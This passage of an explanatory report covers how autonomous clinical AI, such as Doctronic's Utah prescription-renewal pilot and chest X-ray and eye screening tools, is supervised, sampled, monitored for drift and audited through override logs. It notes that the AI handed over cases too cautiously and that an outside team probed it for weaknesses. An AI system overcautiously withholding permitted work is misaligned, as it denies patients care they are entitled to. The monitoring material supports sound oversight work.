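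One clause deals with the "liability sink" problem that Jia and colleagues described. A renewal needs a named prescriber, even if that doctor never saw the case. Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline a company doctor whose only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber, but injured patients can still sue.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

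Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a physician, who judged the handover too cautious in 31% of them.

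The 91% agreement figure is more informative than the other, which counts a case as appropriate if either doctor approves it. That rule can only raise the rate, and a clinic with one reviewer would have no second opinion. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a fall, or the AI never asked, the physician and the AI could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May 2026 *Policy Memorandum* considered whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. Reviewers could then check the patient's answers against that record. The American College of Physicians objected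 that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It also pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

All of these results come from approval before action. The pilot was still in its first stage seven months after launch, so there was no evidence yet of how well supervision works. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

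The handover rate also affects staffing. If the invented service passed on 28% of its requests, doctors would receive 280 a day instead of 100, and handling them at six minutes each would take 28 hours. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state seemed less eager for that change, and in its data sheet it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

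According to the Utah Department of Commerce, several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before its launch, and it included many of the safeguards they suggested. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it learned of the agreement only after the launch, and 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it won't apply in the second, when physicians will no longer review every renewal. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

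### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a physician reviews the first 100 cases and finds no errors. The AI might be excellent, or it might have been lucky. If p is its true error rate, and errors occur independently of each other, the chance of no errors in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

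p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500, the bound falls to 0.6%. Assuming one renewal per patient and no errors, Doctronic's first 250 patients would give a bound of 1.2%, and all 1,250 in the first two stages would give 0.24%. A single error in 500 cases would raise the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

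Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how much harm an error could do. It may well be acceptable for an acne cream, but Doctronic's list of 191 drugs includes blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The first 1,250 patients would average six or seven per drug. Common drugs would have many more and some rare ones might have none, so a clean overall record would reveal very little about errors with flecainide.

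The bound also holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch 60%, as doctors at the invented clinic did when they had to approve every case, it becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5% after 100 cases and 1% after 500. It also applies only to the software version the physicians reviewed. If Doctronic tunes its system to approve cases that it used to hand over, the old record doesn't cover the new approvals, and the count for those should start again.

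Sources disagree about how many decisions physicians will review in Doctronic's second stage. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision for those 1,000 patients, and the state's letter of April 2026 also describes clinician review soon after each prescription. Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that the company will sample 10%. In that case, physicians would have reviewed about 350 cases in total by the end of the stage instead of 1,250. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.9% instead of 0.24%.

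When supervisors review only a sample of cases, the chance that it contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the sample size and p is the error rate.

| Cases in the sample | If 2% are wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 14% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A weekly sample of 50 cases is therefore a decent way to find frequent errors but almost useless for finding rare ones. Over a year, the reviewers would read 2,600 cases and have a 93% chance of seeing at least one error of a kind that occurs once in a thousand cases, but by then the system could have made many such errors.

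The number of cases reviewed matters far more than the percentage. If Doctronic processed 200 renewals in a month, its 5% sample would be ten cases. If 2% of renewals were wrong, a sample of ten would have only an 18% chance of including an error. At 20,000 renewals, 5% would be 1,000 cases. It would make more sense to set a minimum number as well as a percentage, particularly in the early months, when volume is low and the software is least familiar.

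### Why random samples need targeted ones beside them

Suppose the invented clinic is open five days a week and sends out 4,500 unflagged renewals, about 30 of them wrong. A random sample of 50 has a 28% chance of including at least one of the 30. Reading 50 a day would raise the chance to 81% over a week, but at six minutes per case it would take a doctor 25 hours a week.

Some of those hours would be better spent on cases where trouble is likely. If 45 of the week's unflagged renewals, or 1%, are for people over 85 who take ten or more drugs, a random sample of 50 would include none of them in three weeks out of five. A doctor could read all 45 instead.

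The clinic can choose which cases to review by event as well as by patient group. It might read extra cases on the day after a software update, a change at the laboratory or a new entry on the drug list. It could also follow up every renewal that a pharmacist queried. In Utah, an outside team that tried to trick Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, although the state concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users. A random sample of honest patients would be unlikely to reveal such weaknesses.

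Targeted samples can't replace random ones, because they find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to look for. They also give a misleading error rate. Suppose the doctor finds 4 errors among the 45 older patients and none in a random 50 of the other 4,455. Pooling the samples gives 4 errors in 95 cases, or 4.2%. To estimate the overall rate, the clinic has to weight each result by that group's share of the renewals:

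(0.01 × 4/45) + (0.99 × 0/50) ≈ 0.09%

That looks very good, but the upper bound for the second group is 6% by the rule of three. The clinic should start sending the older patients' renewals for approval, and it needs a larger random sample before it can say much about everyone else.

### Eye screening and normal chest X-rays

Autonomous screening has a longer history than autonomous prescribing. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens autonomously for diabetic eye disease. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care sites. It identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. People with a positive result see an eye specialist, and the others come back in a year.

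A specialist soon discovers when the software has referred a healthy person, but if the software misses a disease, perhaps nobody finds out until the next photograph or until the person's sight gets worse. A clinic that learned about errors only from its specialists would hear about nearly all the false alarms and hardly any of the misses, so it needs someone to read a sample of the photographs that the software cleared.

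In 2022 the company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. Oxipit described a staged introduction in which the software first runs on old images, then has its reports checked by radiologists, and only afterwards reports alone.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated what such software would do at four Danish hospitals, using past X-rays from 1,529 patients. Expert radiologists judged 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal. The software would have reported 120 of the normal X-rays by itself and wrongly cleared 10 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. The hospitals' original reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, so the software compared well with ordinary practice.

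These figures also show that auditors should sample from the X-rays the software would have cleared, rather than from all of them. The 10 misses were 0.7% of all the X-rays but 8% of the 130 that would have been cleared. A random sample of 50 from all the X-rays would have had a 28% chance of including a miss, whereas a random 50 from the cleared ones would almost certainly have included several. Auditors have to compare the software's results with careful expert readings, because routine reports would have hidden some of its mistakes.

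Some programmes run with much less supervision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software called CAD4TB can classify X-rays in places that have no trained reader. In an early validation there, it gave a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis a higher score than one without it 84% of the time. A positive result leads to further tests, but a patient with a false negative may go home untreated and infect others. Brown and Yamoah write that patients have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result, and they describe the same gap in eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia.

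Their position paper has no data on how many mistakes better oversight would have caught. Requiring a radiologist for every X-ray would also defeat the purpose of the system where there are no radiologists, and going without screening could easily be worse for patients than imperfect screening. One radiologist at a distant hospital could still read a batch of negative X-rays in a few hours each week, and the clinic wouldn't need a permanent internet connection.

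### How supervision fails

Attention fades faster under supervision than under approval, because the system keeps acting even if the supervisor looks away. A doctor at the invented clinic who glances down a list of 900 renewals, six of them wrong, will probably find none of the errors and feel reassured. The clinic would do better to give the doctor a fixed sample with a deadline and ask for a written verdict on each case before showing the software's decision. It could then check that the review was done, which is hardly possible if the doctor is only told to keep an eye on the list.

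Outcome data often come too late to protect the patients they describe. By the time a blood test reveals slow kidney damage in one patient, the service will have renewed the same drug for many others. Doctronic must report an adverse outcome if it becomes aware of one, but a patient who is hospitalized may never tell the company. The agreement also provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes, but the pilot lasts only twelve months unless the state extends it. A clinic can look for problems sooner, for example by testing the blood of a small group of patients two weeks after renewal or phoning them to ask whether the tablets still suit them.

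An AI system can get worse even if nobody changes it, a problem called **drift**, because patients change, laboratories change their methods, and doctors start to prescribe new drugs. The invented clinic could detect drift by tracking how many renewals the software flags each day. The software normally flags 100 of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 from chance. A common rule is to investigate anything more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means fewer than 72 flags or more than 128. If the software misread new laboratory units, flags might drop to 60, and someone would know by the evening. Real counts vary more than this because Mondays are busy and holidays bring early requests, so the clinic should set its limits from its own past data.

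Poursoltan and colleagues explain that a successful system can appear to deteriorate even when there has been no drift. If an alert leads nurses to treat high-risk patients early, fewer of those patients become seriously ill, and the alert seems to have been wrong about them. Retraining the model on those results could teach it to classify dangerous cases as safe. To distinguish drift from the effect of successful treatment, Poursoltan and colleagues prefer a randomised comparison or, failing that, a staggered introduction in which some wards start later than others.

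Human reviewers can be wrong too. In one study, AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of its disagreements with human reviewers were due to the reviewers' mistakes. When the clinic's auditor and the software disagree, a second doctor should decide which was right before anyone counts an error.

Hospitals have little guidance on what to track. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found only one guideline, which offered limited advice on measures and statistics. Most of the literature used traditional measures such as sensitivity and specificity, with few arguments for choosing them. Calculating those measures requires knowing the right answer for each patient, which a clinic often won't know for months. Counts of flags, refusals and missing test results are cruder but available the same day.

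Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. Suppose the clinic follows 20 measures and sets each alarm so that it goes off by chance on 5% of days. If the measures are independent, staff will face at least one false alarm on 64% of days, and they will soon stop investigating. Setting the limits at three standard deviations would reduce this to about one false alarm every 19 days, but staff would take longer to notice small changes. The clinic could reserve immediate alarms for the few changes that might call for a halt, and leave the rest for the weekly meeting.

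Sometimes nobody is watching for alarms, because the vendor assumes that the hospital is monitoring its patients and the hospital assumes that the vendor is monitoring its product. European law does not fully prevent this. Shojaei and colleagues explain that device law requires manufacturers to detect and report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents. But manufacturers rely on healthcare providers for evidence from practice, and the AI Act has no matching duty to report such trends. If the invented clinic's doctors cancelled a few wrong renewals each week without telling anyone, the company would have no reports from which to detect a trend.

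The contract should therefore state who sends what to whom and how often. The clinic's rota should name a supervisor and a deputy for every hour that the service can send prescriptions. If the clinic can't fill the rota at weekends, the service could still accept requests on Saturday and hold them until Monday, with a duty doctor for patients who are about to run out of medication.

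## Recording an override

An override record shows what the AI proposed or did, what was finally done, who did it, when and why. When a pharmacist at the invented clinic blocks a wrong renewal, the clinic has to know what the pharmacist did and why so that it can protect the next patient too. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act doesn't expressly require such records, so a clinic that wants them should specify them before it signs a contract with the software company.

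### What counts as an override

Two hospitals with the same software could report very different override rates because they define an override differently. One team studying drug alerts, the warnings that appear while a doctor prescribes, first counted an override whenever a physician left an order unchanged after an alert. It then found that many physicians changed the order but later prescribed the original again. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, the team therefore also counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

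A clinic also needs to log refusals to use the system and stops, but it should count them separately from overrides.

| Event | At the invented clinic | How to count it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejection | A doctor declines a flagged renewal. | Override |
| Edit | A doctor approves the renewal at 5 mg instead of 10 mg. | Override |
| Reversal | A pharmacist cancels a renewal that the service has already sent. | Override |
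| Refusal to use the system | A doctor writes the renewal by hand because they distrust the service. | Separately, because the AI made no proposal |
| Stop | The safety lead halts all renewals after a laboratory fault. | Separately, as one event with a list of the interrupted cases |

Refusals to use a system matter because they can make it look better than it is. If the doctors who trust the service least start writing their own renewals, the number of overrides will fall even though the software hasn't improved.

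Staff also need rules for unclear cases, or each person will record them differently. Suppose the AI drafts a reply to a patient with a sore leg. One doctor changes "Hi" to "Dear Mrs Lee", and another adds that she should go to hospital if the leg swells. A workable rule is to count an edit as an override if it changes what the patient takes, does or watches for, as only the second edit does. The software can save the draft and the edited reply, and let the doctor mark an edit as "wording only". Doctors will mislabel some edits, so someone should compare a few of the saved drafts and replies each month.

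A doctor who reads a sepsis alert and carries on as before has rejected its advice, which is an override. If nobody opened the alert, nobody made a decision, and the hospital should log "no response". If it logs unopened alerts as overrides, it might think that its doctors disagree with alerts that it sent to the wrong phone.

The log should also show when clinicians change their minds. On the approval screen proposed earlier, where doctors answer before seeing the AI's proposal, a doctor might choose "refuse", see that the service proposes a renewal, and approve it. This isn't an override, because the final action matches the proposal. The log should still keep the doctor's first answer, because it may be the only sign that the AI influenced the decision. If the doctor approves the renewal and cancels it ten minutes later, that is a reversal, and the log should keep both entries.

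### Why accepted cases belong in the log

A count of overrides means little without the number of cases that people reviewed. At the invented clinic, doctors review 100 flagged renewals a day and override about 13. If they overrode 20 one day, the software might have got worse, or it might have flagged 150 renewals instead of 100, in which case the override rate would still be about 13%.

The choice of denominator can also mislead. Those 13 overrides are 13% of the renewals that doctors reviewed but only 1.3% of the 1,000 that the service handled. Most of the other 900 went out without anyone reviewing them, so the log shouldn't list them as accepted. It should label each case as overridden, accepted after review, or not reviewed. If a doctor later reads an unreviewed case as part of a sample, the clinic can add the result to the log.

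Published figures need the same care. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times. They gave "other" as their reason 81 times, which is 6.5% of all alerts but 11% of overrides.

### One complete record

In this invented example, the service renews a patient's daily blood-pressure tablet and sends the prescription to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval. A pharmacist then notices a new kidney test result and blocks the prescription. The patient's eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, has fallen steeply from 62 to 34. A higher number is generally better.

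| Field | Question | Entry in the invented record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case identifier | Which request does this concern? | R-48213, linked to the patient's record |
| Time | When did the AI act, and when did the person? | Sent 14 October 2026, 10:42:07; blocked 11:55:10 |
| Model and software version | Which version made the proposal? | Model 3.2, with the drug rules of 1 October |
| Input snapshot or reference | What information did the AI have? | eGFR 62 on 3 March; blood pressure 134/82 on 2 October; list of four current drugs |
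| Proposal and stated confidence | What did the AI propose or do, and how sure was it? | Renewed lisinopril 10 mg daily, 28 tablets; confidence 0.97; not flagged |
| Final action | What did people do in the end? | Blocked the renewal; duty doctor told the patient to pause the tablets left at home and ordered a repeat test |
| Person and role | Who overrode the AI? | Staff member 117, pharmacist |
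| Reason | Why? | Service lacked information: eGFR 34, reported at 11:20 today |
| Time spent | How long did the person have the case open? | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| Whether the action had taken effect | Does anyone need to reach the patient or recover a drug? | Prescription at the pharmacy; tablets not yet handed over |
| Later outcome | What happened to the patient? | Added 28 October: eGFR 58 on repeat test; different tablet prescribed; no hospital admission |

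The input snapshot shows that the service based the renewal on the kidney test from March. The new result arrived 38 minutes after the service had acted. Without the snapshot, someone who opened the patient's chart in December would find a poor kidney result and a renewal both dated 14 October, and might conclude that the software had ignored the result. If the laboratory already had the blood sample when the service acted, the clinic could ask the company to hold renewals while a kidney test is pending.

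The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, is also worried about missing inputs. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the AMA's warning that an AI could make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or outdated diagnoses, and that the physician may be unable to verify those inputs.

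A snapshot copies the values the AI used into the log, whereas a reference points to where they are stored. References keep less private data in the log, but laboratories sometimes correct their results, so a reference has to point to the version the AI used. Otherwise, a later reader will see a number the AI never received.

The version field should record settings as well as the model. A clinic that adds a drug to the service's list has changed what the service does, even if the company hasn't changed the model.

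The time a doctor spends on a case is easy to misread. They may leave it open during a phone call, or decide quickly because they saw the patient the day before. A very short time is more informative, since nobody can compare a hospital letter with a drug list in two seconds.

Staff are more likely to leave the outcome blank than any other field, because someone has to return to the case weeks later to fill it in. The clinic could have the software send each override back to a named person after 14 days. If that person can't find out what happened, they should enter "unknown", so that nobody mistakes an empty field for a good result.

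### Getting a usable reason

Software can fill in most of the record, but only the person who overrode the AI knows why. For decades, hospitals' electronic prescribing systems have often asked doctors for a reason when they override a warning about an allergy, a dose or a drug interaction, and many of the answers have been close to useless.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* provides the largest set of figures, from two Saudi hospitals. Staff there overrode about 4.2 million alerts and could choose a reason from a menu of eleven options. They chose no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which records little more than that the override happened. They typed a comment for only 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those comments were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so only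 about one override in a thousand had an intelligible comment.

In smaller studies, doctors gave better reasons but still wrote few comments. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 overrides at one hospital. Physicians gave no reason for 13% of them and typed their own for 0.6%. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, doctors chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation only 18 times.

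Even a meaningful answer may not show whether the doctor rejected the alert's advice. At the single hospital, the most common reasons were that the physician would monitor the patient as recommended (33.0%), would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%), or knew that the patient had already tolerated the combination (25.7%). A doctor who gives either of the first two reasons, for example by continuing a drug but ordering the recommended blood test, has arguably taken the advice, yet the system records an override. These reasons also describe only what the doctor intends to do, so the hospital would have to check laboratory records to find out whether the test was done. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found similar reasons to be common elsewhere.

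The kidney-disease alert had a shorter list, with four specific reasons and "other". Doctors chose "other" for only 11% of the overrides and typed 98 comments, about one for every eight overrides. Some comments said that the decision belonged to another doctor, that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, or that the alert disrupted the doctor's work. In the coded answers, doctors said they planned to repeat the blood-pressure measurement in 38% of overrides and to review the patient's chart in 25%, which suggests that the alert often appeared before they were ready to act on it.

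This is encouraging evidence for short lists with optional text, but not proof, because the studies covered different alerts in different places and none compared a short list with a long one in the same clinic. The studies also concern warnings about a doctor's own order. A clinician who overrides the invented service is changing a decision that the software proposed or made, and so may have more to say.

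The invented clinic could offer these reasons:

- The service lacked information, such as a new test result.
- The service had the information but misread or overlooked it.
- The proposal didn't suit this patient, for example because of a side effect.
- The patient wanted something else.
- There was a practical problem, such as a drug shortage.
- I wasn't sure and asked a colleague.
- Other.

The first two reasons are separate because different people have to fix them. Missing information is usually a problem for whoever runs the connection to the laboratory, and a misreading is usually one for the software company. "I wasn't sure" lets people answer honestly instead of choosing a more confident answer they don't believe. The list has no option like "physician approved override". If the same comment keeps appearing under "other", the clinic can add a reason for it.

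Requiring a reason makes rejecting a proposal slightly harder than approving it. The clinic can reduce this effect by blocking the renewal as soon as the pharmacist presses "block" and asking for the reason afterwards. A busy pharmacist could answer at the end of the session, but probably shouldn't wait until the next day, when they may have forgotten the case.

The software shouldn't fill in the reason for an override. In the sample case, it could detect that a kidney result had arrived before the pharmacist acted, and infer that this was the reason. The inference would be right this time, but staff would get used to accepting whatever the software suggested, and the clinic's records would end up containing the software's explanations of overrides instead of the staff's.

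### Keeping the log accurate and private

The software should record the times, versions, inputs, proposal and final action automatically. Staff who have to copy these between screens will make mistakes and miss entries on busy days. Automatic recording is consistent with the draft international logging standard, which lists human interventions among the events that trigger a log entry, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025).

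AESIA wants records to be accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes. The simplest protection is a log that people can add to but not delete from. If the pharmacist picked the wrong reason, the correction becomes a new entry with the time and the name of the person who made it, and the original stays visible.

A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. The software computes a short code, or hash, from the contents of each entry together with the previous entry's hash:

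hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the function that computes the hash. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 500 onwards, so the clinic should send the latest hash to a separate organisation each evening. Anyone could then compare that copy with the clinic's. This protects entries only after the software has written them, so it can't reveal that the software recorded the wrong thing.

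Clock errors are often overlooked, but they can change what appears to have gone wrong. In the sample record, the software does not appear to have ignored the kidney result, because the service acted at 10:42 and the laboratory reported at 11:20. But if the service's clock was 45 minutes slow, the service really acted at 11:27, seven minutes after the result was available, and the case would look like a software fault. The service, the laboratory and the pharmacy should all synchronise their clocks with the same source, and the clinic should receive an alert if one of them drifts by more than a few seconds.

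A clinic often has to keep an override record for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. The reason for changing a patient's treatment normally belongs in the medical record. German law, for example, generally requires doctors to keep these records for ten years after treatment ends. The clinic could copy the proposal, the final action and the reason into the patient's record, and keep the full log at least until the time limit for legal claims has passed. It could delete routine technical data, such as memory use, much sooner.

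Long retention increases the risk to privacy. The log contains diagnoses, test results and drugs, so the EU's data-protection law applies to it in Europe. In the United States, the Minnesota Medical Association's AI task force (2026) notes that federal patient-privacy laws cover patient information that AI systems use. People who look for patterns in the log rarely need names, so the clinic can give them a copy in which a code replaces each patient's identity, and keep the key elsewhere. The software company may need only the version, the inputs, the proposal and the coded reason. Staff need to check free text before it leaves the clinic, because a comment such as "daughter rang, now at St Mary's" can identify someone.

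Staff also have privacy concerns, since the log shows who made each decision and how long they took. Doctors may approve proposals they doubt if they expect trouble for overriding too often, or leave cases open without working on them if they expect trouble for being too fast. Either would make the log less reliable and the care worse.

A clinic can promise in writing that routine reports will show results for teams, and that managers will open an individual's entries only to investigate harm to a patient or a specific, serious concern. The system would record every time someone opened those entries, so staff could check that managers kept to the rule. The clinic can't promise that nobody will ever use the log against a member of staff, because a court or regulator may demand it.

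### Liability for overriding and for accepting

A clinician can get into legal trouble for rejecting a correct proposal or for accepting a wrong one, as the doctor in the thyroid example found. In American malpractice cases, the usual test is whether the clinician acted as a reasonably prudent clinician would have in the same situation. The AI's advice may be evidence, but following it is not a complete defence.

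In KevinMD's *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), a physician who reviewed cases for the Texas Medical Board recalls that the reviews focused on what the doctor knew and documented and what a prudent physician would have done, and that nobody asked about the software's terms of service. The physician adds that a disclaimer can make the doctor's position worse, because the doctor has agreed in writing that the judgment was theirs alone. This is one person's account of a state medical board, and a civil court may give contracts more weight.

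Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable because the tool's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A company with such a licence has a financial reason to insist on a doctor's approval, whether or not the doctor is likely to catch the tool's errors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. Liability probably depends on the state, the contract and the type of claim.

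On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework on who should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures that involve clinical AI, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). The framework gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians can't be the barrier between AI and patient harm when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, a hospital may have to cover the vendor's costs when a patient sues.

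Two weeks later, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require physicians to use a particular product to be held responsible for harmful errors that result.

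None of this is law, and the AMA is lobbying for its own members. Its case is good when a physician had no choice about the tool and no way to check its inputs, but weaker when the physician could have opened the laboratory result and didn't. Much would depend on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require doctors to review every proposal, a doctor who approves fifty renewals without opening them hasn't used the product as intended and might lose the protection. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring duties that don't account for a product's risk.

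How these arguments apply to a real patient will often depend on the records. In the invented kidney case, the entry supports the pharmacist, who found a new result, acted before the patient received the tablets and gave a reason. It also helps the software company, because the software didn't have the result when it acted. The entry could hurt the clinic if someone had already asked for renewals to wait for pending tests and the clinic had done nothing.

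Suppose instead that the pharmacist had released the tablets and the patient had ended up in hospital. If the log showed that the new result was on the screen and the pharmacist closed the case after two seconds, the log would be evidence against the pharmacist. If it showed 300 cases in the pharmacist's queue that morning, the pharmacist's lawyer could use it against whoever set the workload. If the screen had displayed only the old result, the company would have to explain why.

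A pattern of overrides can matter more than a single entry. If the clinic's staff had overridden forty renewals because of the same misreading and sent the company a report each month, the company could hardly argue that it didn't know about the fault, and neither could the clinic if it had kept the service running.

A reason should therefore be short and factual, such as "eGFR 34 today, was 62" rather than "AI useless again", so that it helps the next clinician as well as any court. Nobody should alter an entry after a patient has been harmed, but the person who wrote it can add a dated note if something is missing. Once the clinic expects a claim, it should also suspend routine deletion of the relevant logs, because American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence.

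Much of that evidence may be on the software company's servers, and the company could be the clinic's opponent in court. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. But lawsuits are slow, so the clinic would do better to receive its own copy of the log every night, in a format it can read without the company's help.

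## What override records can and cannot show

Suppose doctors at a clinic must approve each prescription renewal before the AI issues it, and last month's log contains no overrides. The AI may have been right every time, or the doctors may have approved everything without looking. The log would be the same either way, because it records only whether the doctor agreed with the AI, and a doctor can agree with a mistake.

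With the clinic's original figures, a day's 1,000 proposals divide like this:

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor overrides | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's proposal is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| AI's proposal is right | 970 | 10 | 980 |
| Total | 978 | 22 | 1,000 |

The log shows only the bottom row. If a second doctor checked all 22 overrides, the clinic would learn that about 12, or 55%, were right. It wouldn't learn about the 8 wrong renewals that its doctors accepted unless someone also audited accepted cases.

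Very different clinics can also produce the same 22 overrides. Here is the invented clinic beside two others, also invented.

| Clinic | Wrong proposals | Caught | Right proposals changed | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Errors accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 20 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 55% | 8 |
| Better software, vigilant doctors | 10 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 45% | 0 |
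| Poor software, inattentive doctors | 100 | 13 | 9 | 22 | 59% | 87 |

An auditor who read only the overrides would rank the third clinic first, although its doctors let through 87 errors a day.

High agreement is just as hard to interpret. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in which an AI grader and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes. The grader can reach that figure while finding 90% of the unsafe notes if half the notes are unsafe, but it can also reach it while missing every unsafe note if there are only five.

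The override rate also depends on which cases doctors review. With the same software, doctors override about 13% of renewals when they review only the 10% that are flagged, compared with 2.2% when they review all of them.

### When experts checked the overrides

Researchers have often asked experts to review patients' records and judge whether doctors' overrides of drug alerts were appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in primary care, and *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* covers a mixed sample of drug alerts from an emergency department in Seoul.

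| Alerts | Number | Overridden | Overrides that experts judged | Judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney alerts, American outpatients | 4,120 | 78% | 289 | 29% |
| Drug-interaction alerts, American primary care | 24,849 | 60% | 496 | 68% |
| Mixed drug alerts, Seoul | 382 | 93% | 355 | 96% |

The override rate did not reliably show whether the doctors were right. The Seoul doctors overrode the most and had the best reasons, since only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient. Those alerts were chosen because doctors often overrode them, so the hospital's alerts as a whole were probably relevant more often. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. All five studies that examined harm found more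 adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

The Seoul study is unusual because its reviewers judged accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. Doctors responded appropriately to 92% of all alerts, but almost all of those appropriate responses were overrides of irrelevant alerts. The overall rate doesn't show that doctors followed 13 of the 28 relevant alerts and overrode the other 15.

An override can be inappropriate even when the reason given for it is plausible. In Cho and colleagues' study, the most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but experts judged only 58 of those 180 overrides appropriate.

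### Overrides of machine-learning tools

Machine-learning tools have been studied less often than rule-based drug alerts, and mostly outside routine care, but they are more like the invented service.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 ear images alone and again three months later with an AI's advice. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. They then accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (32%). Junior residents were right in 17% of their rejections, professors in 42% and senior residents in 47%.

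Radiologists did far better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones. When at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. The two results are compatible because the ear software was right on 95% of the images, so anyone who disagreed with it was probably wrong. The fracture figure counts only disagreements that most of the radiologists shared. A clinic normally has only one doctor's override, which is much weaker evidence.

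Other studies add to the spread:

- Examiners looking for changes in the gullet disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*.
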